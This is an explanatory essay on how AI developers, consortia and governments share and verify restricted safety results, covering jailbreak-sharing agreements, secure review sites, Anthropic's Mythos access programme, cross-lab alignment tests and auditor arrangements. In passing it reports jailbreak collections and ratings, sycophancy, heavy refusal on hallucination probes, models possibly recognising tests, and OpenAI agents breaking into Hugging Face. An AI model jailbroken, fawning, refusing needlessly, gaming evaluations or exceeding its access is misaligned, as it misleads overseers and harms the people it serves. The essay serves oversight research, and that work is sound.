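Recipients may use the information for nine safety or security purposes: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, preparing for incidents, looking for gaps in their own systems, strengthening safeguards, running evaluations, doing safety research, setting internal policies and training models for safety. The last use is probably the hardest to police. A company may turn what it learns into artificial training examples if it uses them to fix a known safety gap. But training that makes a model safer can also make it more useful to customers, as happened with RLHF, so a company could follow this rule in good faith and still gain commercially.

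The Forum argues that the narrow scope lets it bring together the teams who work on each problem and keeps companies willing to take part. But the three categories describe dangers, so a better method of supervising a model does not clearly fit any of them, although the Forum says members have also exchanged improved safety protocols. The agreement therefore looks better suited to sharing warnings than to ending "safety hoarding".

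The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It has published no further details about them.

#### The first year

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and had used them to improve their models. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing those responses. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and wanted to distribute tools too sensitive to publish. By May it was also exploring exchanges with governments.

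In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the rating depends on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easily someone could deploy it. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. With a shared scale, partners in a consortium could agree in advance to report any flaw above a certain score to every affected developer within a day.

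#### What outsiders cannot verify

The text of the agreement is not public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists the three categories but omits the text, which is also missing from the list of documents in the Forum's *Publications*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many warnings the members have exchanged, how fast they travelled, whether one company supplied most of them, or what happens to a member that misuses one. The Forum is also the only source for its claim that sharing has led to concrete improvements. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of the jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish its rules, a yearly count of warnings and how long a fix typically takes without helping attackers much.

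The most specific complaint a critic could fairly make is that the Forum's members are using a safety channel to protect their revenue. A Bloomberg story of April 2026, published in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, and the companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing this against their terms of service. The copies can undercut the originals on price, and US officials reportedly estimate that American laboratories lose billions of dollars in profit a year as a result. OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies' general defence is that copied models often lack safeguards, for example against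 helping someone create a deadly pathogen. Both motives can be genuine, but without the agreement's text outsiders cannot check whether it covers distillation. Even on distillation, the companies share less than they might because they are unsure what competition law allows.

The Forum wants voluntary sharing kept separate from incident reporting, in which a company must tell an authority about a serious event. It argues that companies would share less with one another if telling a competitor about a near miss automatically created a duty to report it. This is plausible, but the separation also means that six companies could know about a dangerous capability before any government does. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed an early-warning process for this situation, with recommendations on how governments and industry should decide whom to tell first.

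### Labels, lists and intermediaries

Computer-security teams have exchanged sensitive warnings for decades, and most of them mark each message with the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol and issued its current version in 2022. The sender chooses one of five labels, and a recipient who wants to pass the message further than the label allows must ask the sender.

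| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Navaie's L2, controlled access, could correspond to anything from RED to GREEN, so a consortium that adopts both schemes would know much more precisely what "controlled" means. The labels are easy to learn and stay with the document, but they cover only who may see it. A partner could respect an AMBER label and still store the file on an insecure laptop, or use it to train a more capable model. The consortium would need to add storage rules and a list of permitted uses like the Forum's. It should also decide whether staff may paste labelled material into an outside company's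 AI assistant, which would give that company a copy.

Conjecture, a London AI company, published a simpler scheme for its own staff in July 2022. Secret information went only to specific individuals, private information to a fixed group, and public information to everyone. Each secret project had a document listing who knew about it and where they could keep the information. Such a list is worth copying, because after a leak the partners can see at once whom to ask and which systems to check. The policy itself is now mainly of historical interest, and one company's rules for its employees are weak evidence of how competitors would behave.

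A need-to-know list also limits the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 readers and about 87% with 200. For the full 400-question test, partners would therefore want RED and a short list, even though AMBER+STRICT sounds restrictive. The drawback is that a reviewer may not be allowed to consult a colleague who would have spotted a mistake.

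When recipients need the lesson of an incident but not the details, an intermediary can take the full report, remove whatever is sensitive and circulate the rest. American aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots and controllers report mistakes to NASA, which strips out names and other identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator pays for the system but has NASA collect the reports, because people would hesitate to admit mistakes to the body that can suspend their licences.

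A nonprofit could do the same for safeguards. A developer would send it a jailbreak, and the nonprofit would tell the other developers what type of weakness to test for, without sharing the working prompt or the sender's name. A developer that found the weakness in its own model could then ask for the full version. Removing names works less well in a group of six than among thousands of pilots, because members can often guess whose model a report describes. Partial detail can also reveal more than the sender intends, as Semgrep's tests on software flaws suggested. An intermediary that holds everyone's worst findings also becomes the most attractive target in the network, so it needs better security than any partner would need for its own material.

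### Should the material travel, or the people?

The simplest way to share a restricted result is to send an encrypted copy. The recipient can study it with its own tools and at its own pace, which suits an urgent warning about a flaw. But the sender cannot get the copy back, and the material is only as safe as the least careful recipient keeps it. Each recipient would need to store the file away from ordinary company systems, restrict and log access, report any breach quickly and delete the file when the work ends, though the sender has little way to verify the deletion.

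The alternative is to keep the material at one secure site and let partners work on it there, in person or through a controlled connection. Britain's Office for National Statistics does this with confidential data on people and businesses. Accredited researchers run their analyses inside its system, and staff check the results before the researchers can take them away. The host can see who opened what, and can withdraw access the same day. A site for dangerous AI material would need computers with no open route to the internet, vetted staff and similar checks on everything that leaves. A visitor could still remember ten questions from a set of 400, but copying the whole set would be much harder.

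Testing a model is awkward when the testers want to keep their questions private and the developer wants to protect the model. If the testers send their questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may end up with a copy. Anthropic, for example, retains data from the use of its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. If the developer instead hands over the model, the testers hold an asset worth far more than the test. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal as double-blind, meaning that the evaluator cannot reach the model's parameters and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. They think secure methods are possible, but these still have to be engineered, and nobody has settled how much access each kind of test requires.

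Governments can also offer classified sites. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes agreements that the US centre made with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and developers may supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Such a version is dangerous in itself, which is a strong reason to keep it in one place. But many foreign scientists could not enter a classified site, so it suits a national programme better than an international consortium.

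#### Working together without handing over data

Several techniques let partners compute a joint result while each keeps its own data. In federated learning, each partner trains a shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. Secure aggregation hides the individual contributions and reveals only their total. Trusted execution uses special hardware to stop a computer's operator from seeing what runs on it. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, warn that each technique protects against something different and that combining techniques does not simply combine their protections.

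Secure aggregation lets partners calculate a total without revealing their individual figures, but some partners can still work out another's figure by pooling their own. Suppose five developers use it to count the successful attacks they suffered last month, and the total is 50. If four of them share their figures with each other and these add up to 43, they know that the fifth had 7, even though the system worked as designed.

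Kotevska and colleagues propose six questions that any promise of confidentiality should answer. They wrote the questions for scientific collaborations in general, but they also apply to the 400-question test at a secure site.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What needs protection? | The questions and answers |
| From whom? | The developer of the model under test, and visiting reviewers |
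| How could it get out? | Computer logs, visitors' notes, detailed results |
| What may leave the site? | The overall score and scores on broad topics |
| What do the partners promise? | That no question or answer leaves in writing |
| What evidence supports the promise? | Access records, and a check of every file and device on the way out |

This promise leaves something out. The partners may also want to hide the fact that a developer is taking the test at all, since a sudden burst of testing could tell competitors that a new model is nearly ready. Kotevska and colleagues show how the timing of joint computing runs, combined with a public membership list, can reveal who took part even when every other protection holds. They express the stronger promise as a limit on what an observer can learn:

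Pr(what the observer sees | partner took part) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(what the observer sees | partner did not)

The smaller ε is, the less the observer learns. An observer who starts out 50% sure that a partner took part can end up at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, but up to 88% sure if ε is 2. Kotevska and colleagues offer this limit as a target, and none of the arrangements in their worked example meets it. A small consortium may have to accept that its members will know roughly who is testing what.

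### Sharing between rival states

The precautions described so far are meant for partners who compete but broadly accept the same laws. Rival governments cannot rely on a common court, yet they have sometimes shared safety technology. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

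Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The research might make AI more capable everywhere. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose other national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers are trying to protect. The rival might also use the project to do harm directly, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They then consider four areas of research.

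| Area | Main concern | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or data centre | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, or a rival may build in a way to cheat | Better |
| Protocols, or agreed safety procedures | A state may steer them to favour its own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure, such as shared software and computing power | A rival may divert it to other uses or tamper with it | Harder |
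| Evaluations | Methods may reveal secrets or help to improve a model | Harder |

Verification suits cooperation because the parties can limit it to claims they already know about. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find faults. Protocols also suit cooperation because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Even for the security of model weights, countries could agree on a standard while each keeps its own defences private. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), a recent example of work on protocols, advises developers on writing public documents that describe how their models should behave.

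Evaluations are harder to share, partly because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the idea into some of their products. A rival that learned a similar new technique from a joint test could use it at once.

This ranking comes from reasoning about risks and does not weigh them against benefits. Bucknall and colleagues say that states should not avoid the harder areas. The ranking is still discouraging for restricted research, because the two areas best suited to cooperation between rivals involve the fewest restricted results. A joint test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would fall in the most difficult area and would also involve national secrets.

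The Singapore Consensus looks for "areas of mutual interest", research and information that developers would want to share widely, even with competitors. Its examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management frameworks succeed or fail. Song and colleagues also include some work on dangerous capabilities. A country that finds that a new system could help criminals anywhere may want to warn others so that they can prepare. But methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

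The two papers are therefore closer than their lists suggest. Rivals could share the finding that a model is dangerous while keeping the testing method secret. The papers' agreement is not independent evidence, because the Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea and several people, including Bengio, contributed to both. In practice, a government that receives a warning from a rival without the testing method may also suspect a trick to slow down its own developers.

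### Choosing defenders: access to Claude Mythos Preview

The arrangements above mostly share information. In April 2026 Anthropic shared a capability by giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

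Partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and the open-source software they rely on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It kept control of the model, so it could cut off a partner that misused it, whereas it could not take back a document it had shared.

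The original agreements included confidentiality protections, which Anthropic says the partners had requested. The company relaxed them in May. Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* reports that partners could then share findings, tools and code with outside security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes a spokesperson who presented the change as a sign that the programme had matured. About a week before the news broke, OpenAI had announced a similar programme, Daybreak, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* describes as much less secretive from the start. The lesson for a consortium is that defenders need to pass on what they find, because a company that discovers a flaw in shared software cannot fully protect itself if it may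 not tell the people who maintain it.

#### The objection about power

Bengio's complaint, like the one in Schneier on Security, was about who had made the choice. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, that private individuals should not decide what happens to everyone else's infrastructure. The companies in the first group were all American. The Bank of England had to press Anthropic to give British banks access, and regulators and executives elsewhere in Europe said they had no access and did not know how exposed they were. Bengio wanted a public agency, like the one that approves medicines in the United States, to oversee such decisions, and an international agreement that included China.

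Anthropic's choice had a practical defence. Many of the first partners make software used worldwide, so a repair at Microsoft or in the Linux kernel also protects a hospital outside the project. Fifty organisations are also easier to vet than fifty thousand. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This defence is weaker for software that only one country or company uses. Its owner gained nothing from repairs elsewhere, and faced attackers whose own models were improving. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

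In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards first. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Ranking applicants by how many people an attack could affect is defensible, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. In October it opened a programme that let security teams apply for three levels of access. It now also sells the public a version of the newest model with safeguards that limit dangerous uses.

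Wider access answers part of Bengio's objection, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. At the launch, it suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for the work. Such a body would have to decide on applicants quickly, since a defender who waits six months for approval may get the tool after attackers do. It could publish its criteria and let rejected applicants appeal, as Navaie proposed for restricted papers.

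A government might still overrule an independent body. Later in 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all access to a successor model, Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access, with the government's approval, for a set of American organisations. Partners abroad who build their defences around one company's model also depend on that company's government.

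## How can unpublished results be checked?

A partner that receives a restricted result still has to decide whether to believe it, as does a regulator who is told only that a model passed a secret test. In most of science, peer review and replication help readers decide, and both depend on people outside the original team seeing the evidence.

### What secrecy takes away

In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few specialists to read a paper before publication. They judge whether the method suits the question and whether the data support the conclusion, but they rarely repeat the work. In a replication, another team repeats the study. Rerunning the original code on the original data can catch calculation mistakes, while collecting new data can also show that the conclusion depended on something peculiar to the first study.

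Partners can preserve some of the scrutiny that open publication provides. They can invite specialists to read all 400 questions at a secure site, or ask a second team to rerun the test. But they lose the critics they would never have thought to invite, who may find the mistake, as Saarinen did with the June paper on HAWK. They also lose the chance that other researchers will build on a result and, over time, notice that it does not hold. Readers who cannot see the evidence must trust whoever chose the reviewers.

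*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences come with the least evidence. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary public test to check a score reported in a paper. But when a developer reports that outside testers found no significant help with weapons, it almost never publishes the testers' procedure or explains where it set the threshold. Even for the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, key sections of the risk report were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the findings that mattered for safety.

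### How often does anyone check open work?

Publishing the evidence lets outsiders check it but does not ensure that they will. In a small pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove the central claim. None of the papers cited any of these.

None of the ten alignment papers in the pilot had such verification, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for the share of alignment papers that do. When none of *n* papers has it, the interval's upper limit is 1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²), or 3.84 / 13.84 for ten papers. The pilot therefore suggests that verification is uncommon, but the sample is too small to show how uncommon. If one alignment paper in ten had it, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 35% of the time.

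Navaie coded all the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. Four of the papers concerned RLHF and only one concerned robustness, so the sample provides little evidence about differences between fields. The count also includes only checks that a paper cites, so it misses any that came later. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. If it also found no verification in 30 papers, the upper limit on the verification rate would fall to about 11%.

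Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, but none of the ten had its results tested by someone else. If a consortium had one outside team properly test each important restricted result, it could produce better evidence than much of the open literature offers.

### Weakening the claims that nobody may check

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote their May 2026 proposal for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but a consortium could adopt most of it. The proposal covers papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, for instance because it falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. A paper on a small model would also count if it reports a test for certain dangerous abilities. A bare test score is exempt unless the authors use it to support a claim that the model is safe enough.

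Authors would attach a list of their safety claims, with the evidence needed to judge each one and who may see that evidence. They would also state which model version they tested, in what setting, and what uncertainty remains. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially increase risk | Everyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
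| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong claim, with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Nobody outside the team | Nothing that would justify releasing a model |

Navaie's disclosure levels determine who may read a document, but these tiers also limit what its authors may conclude from it. Authors could mention a claim in the restricted tier as background, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

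Suppose researchers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and make three claims about it in a paper. The first is that refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. The second is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about weapons. This claim goes to confidential reviewers. The third is that 90 days of monitoring revealed no rise in incidents. No outsider may examine the monitoring records, so this claim can serve only as background.

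The imagined reviewers accept the claim about the private prompts but have three reservations, which readers would learn about without seeing any of those prompts. First, the AI model that graded the answers disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors had not allowed for this. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 grades could be wrong. Second, the authors had not tested the model being evaluated as an agent. Third, they had not checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

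#### Who would do the reviewing?

NeurIPS has no secure site of its own, so Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a federation of hosts that already handle sensitive material, including national AI institutes, nonprofit evaluators such as METR, and university laboratories. The conference would match each claim to a host with the right expertise, which would also stop authors from choosing a lenient one. Reviewers would work inside the host's system, keep no copies and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. A central panel would compare the statements to see whether different hosts applied the same standard.

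A federation, like Bengio's network of laboratories, can survive the loss of one host. The risk of leaks would be lower than in that network, because each host would hold only the papers assigned to it.

The first trial would cover at most five papers, and each would take 40 to 60 hours of reviewers' time. A consortium that produced 40 results a year would need about 2,000 hours to review them all this way, so it would probably have to reserve full review for claims that could affect a model's release.

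#### Objections and replies

Vishwarupe and colleagues would not force anyone to publish tests for dangerous abilities, which some people will say are too sensitive to share at all. They point out that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified science already examine material the public cannot see. This answers the objection well for the 400-question test, but less well when a developer cannot show its evidence even to vetted specialists. The developer must then give up its strongest conclusion, even if that conclusion is true. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this because they think a claim too secret for any independent review should carry less weight.

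Developers could also avoid the conference by publishing safety claims in their own reports, and stricter rules might lead them to do this more often. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit major papers to NeurIPS because peer review gives the work a standing that a company report lacks. This is their weakest reply, because the claims that justify releasing a model usually appear in the developer's own report on launch day, long before a conference could review them. A consortium has more leverage because it can make the rule a condition of membership.

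Another objection is that a test may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, and repeating such a test would only repeat the error. The required description of the model and setting would help readers see how the test differs from ordinary use, but it would not make the test a better predictor.

Reviewers might also leak the evidence or be too close to the companies they judge. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three-year terms, records of who opened what, and a ban on reviewing co-authors from the past five years. Strict rules on conflicts of interest will shrink the pool of qualified people, which they concede is already small and overlaps with the companies.

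### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models through the other's developer API. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day in August. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their own models that would otherwise have blocked the tests, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

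Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside two of its own models. A version of Claude invented the situations and simulated the users, starting from 250 prompts. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was scoring. No model from either company was severely misaligned. Overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users.

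OpenAI found that Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke invented facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Those two OpenAI models refused less often and made more things up.

Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Anthropic built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using them in about 6% of conversations. One set of OpenAI's tests reused prompts that people had devised while attacking OpenAI's own models, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI corrected for those mistakes.

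The exercise tested models that customers could already use, and neither company examined the evidence behind the other's unpublished claims. Anthropic's results did, however, broadly match OpenAI's earlier finding that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to perform best on safety tests. A partner would need the original test materials or access to an unreleased model to check a restricted result in the same way.

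Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers know a competitor's models less well than their own. They see publishing the test materials as a way to reach more people. Partners cannot publish the 400-question test, so they have more reason to test for one another despite the effort. They should also secure access by contract. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the exercise in a dispute over terms of use.

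### Checks that partners can add themselves

#### Replication by a second partner

A second partner can repeat a restricted study without anyone publishing it. How much this adds depends on how differently the second team works. Suppose 20 of 100 safety claims are wrong, and the second team spots 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. Of the 76 claims that pass, 4 are wrong, or about 5%. If the second team shares the first team's blind spot on half of the wrong claims, perhaps because both use the same automatic grader, 84 claims pass and 12 of them are wrong, or about 14%.

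A partner can confirm a model's score by rerunning the same 400 questions, but it would have to write new questions or use another method to find out whether the score measures help with biological weapons. Agreement between two developers is also less convincing if both want to release similar models, so a partner that sells no models makes a better second team.

Repeating every study would cost too much, and Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose which ones to repeat. If the partners repeat 4 of their 40 results each year, they have only a 10% chance of picking a falsified result when there is just one, and about a 43% chance of picking at least one when a team has falsified five.

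#### Plans registered in advance

Researchers can register a plan before they begin, stating what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what would count as failure. Without such a plan, they can try many analyses and report the most reassuring result. If each analysis has a 5% chance of producing a reassuring result by luck, a team that tries 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of getting at least one such result.

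A restricted project could publish its plan without the hazardous details. Navaie compares this to how drug companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug.

A registered plan lets a reviewer see whether the researchers changed their question after seeing the results, but it cannot prove that the data are genuine or that the method was sound. A dishonest team can run the experiment first and register the plan later, or register several plans and report only the one that worked. A nonprofit host could make this harder by withholding the test questions until a plan is on file, and by publishing the number of plans that never led to a report. Plans suit fixed tests better than open-ended searches for jailbreaks, where researchers decide what to try next based on what they have just found.

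#### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets partners prove later what a document said on a given date, without revealing its contents at the time. They run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same one. If the partners publish the fingerprint of a test plan on 1 February 2027, and an auditor who is shown the plan a year later computes the same fingerprint, the plan must have existed in exactly that form by the earlier date.

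Short or predictable files need extra protection. If a file contained only a score out of 400, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 401 possible scores and see which one matched. The partners can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping the number secret until the auditor arrives.

Researchers can also fingerprint each of the 400 questions separately, combine the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, and publish that one. An auditor can later choose 20 questions at random and confirm that they belong to the original set without seeing the other 380. If 40 of the 400 were faulty, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time.

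A matching fingerprint does not prove that a document is true or complete. A company could commit to ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true. Navaie recommends tamper-evident logs for the most important research. In one common design, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so nobody can delete one unnoticed. The log will still omit any experiment that nobody recorded. Partners who rely on a commitment for many years should make a new one with a stronger fingerprint function before advances in code-breaking weaken the old one.

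### What will the White House accord's auditors see?

People outside the project who distrust all the partners need someone else to look at the evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have joined the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI), which the White House released on 29 September 2026. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to have an independent assessor check whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The assessors will therefore judge a company's safety systems, and may never look at a research result unless one of those systems depends on it.

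Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also fails to define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined. The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, although Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their access will depend on what each company agrees to show them.

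Anthropic has promised the broader access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has a weaker claim to independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

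OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and presented the work as support for its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs, though the actual terms vary a good deal.

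| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with selected models and staff |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during a very large training run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
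| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", undefined; mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but with some publication |

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says the programme falls well short of this because none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

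Apollo's terms on publication are the most useful model for a consortium. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know which conclusions to discount, much as Vishwarupe and colleagues want.

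Auditors also need time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated, spending a total of six days on site. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports that the researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said these agents had significantly worse judgement than people and often left out key details.

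## What do charity, export and competition law allow?

Even with a secure site, a review procedure and auditors, partners may run into laws based on the assumption that researchers will publish. Charity law gives tax relief to research partly because the public can use the results. American export law does not restrict published research, but it can require a licence before a foreign colleague reads an unpublished result. Competition law limits agreements between rival companies, whether or not they publish. Courts and regulators have hardly begun to apply these laws to AI safety, so partners have to reason from the general rules and from cases in other fields.

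### US charity law: research "in the public interest"

An American nonprofit that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code generally pays no income tax, and donors can usually deduct what they give. Scientific research can qualify, but only if it is in the public interest. The Treasury regulation on this point, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), gives three alternative routes:

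- **Publication:** the organisation makes its results "available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis".
- **Government work:** it does the research for the United States, a state or local government, or a federal agency.
- **Public benefit:** its research is "directed toward benefiting the public".

A host that vets its readers cannot use the publication route for restricted results, but the public-benefit route looks more promising. The regulation's examples are research that helps to educate university students, research that leads to a publication, the search for a cure for a disease, and work that attracts industry to a region. Only the second depends on publication. A host could argue that preventing an epidemic benefits the public as much as curing a disease does, even if few people ever read the research. This argument is sensible, but it is untested because none of the examples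 involves research that is too dangerous to publish.

The closest official guidance concerns commercial secrecy. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) considers a scientific nonprofit that did research for paying companies. The research was in the public interest if the nonprofit published promptly or waited only long enough for the sponsor to secure a patent, but not if it withheld results because the sponsor wanted to keep a process secret or control when the news came out. Publication had to be "adequate and timely" and include substantially everything useful to interested members of the public.

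Delaying publication while developers repair a flaw is like delaying it for a patent, since both delays have a definite purpose and an end. Permanent restriction is harder to defend, because the host would have to argue that the 1976 ruling depended on the sponsor's business interest and that its own motive is different. Navaie's signed template would help show that motive, because it records who might misuse a result and when the committee will reconsider. A contract that let a sponsor veto publication would weaken the host's case.

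A host can keep its exemption even if one project doesn't qualify as exempt research. The IRS treated the secret projects in the 1976 ruling as an unrelated business, which normally means that the nonprofit owes tax on the profits. The regulation also lets an exempt organisation do some research that serves no exempt purpose, as long as this isn't its main reason for existing. A university could therefore take on a few restricted projects with little risk to its exemption, but a nonprofit that does only restricted research has no other work to support its claim to one.

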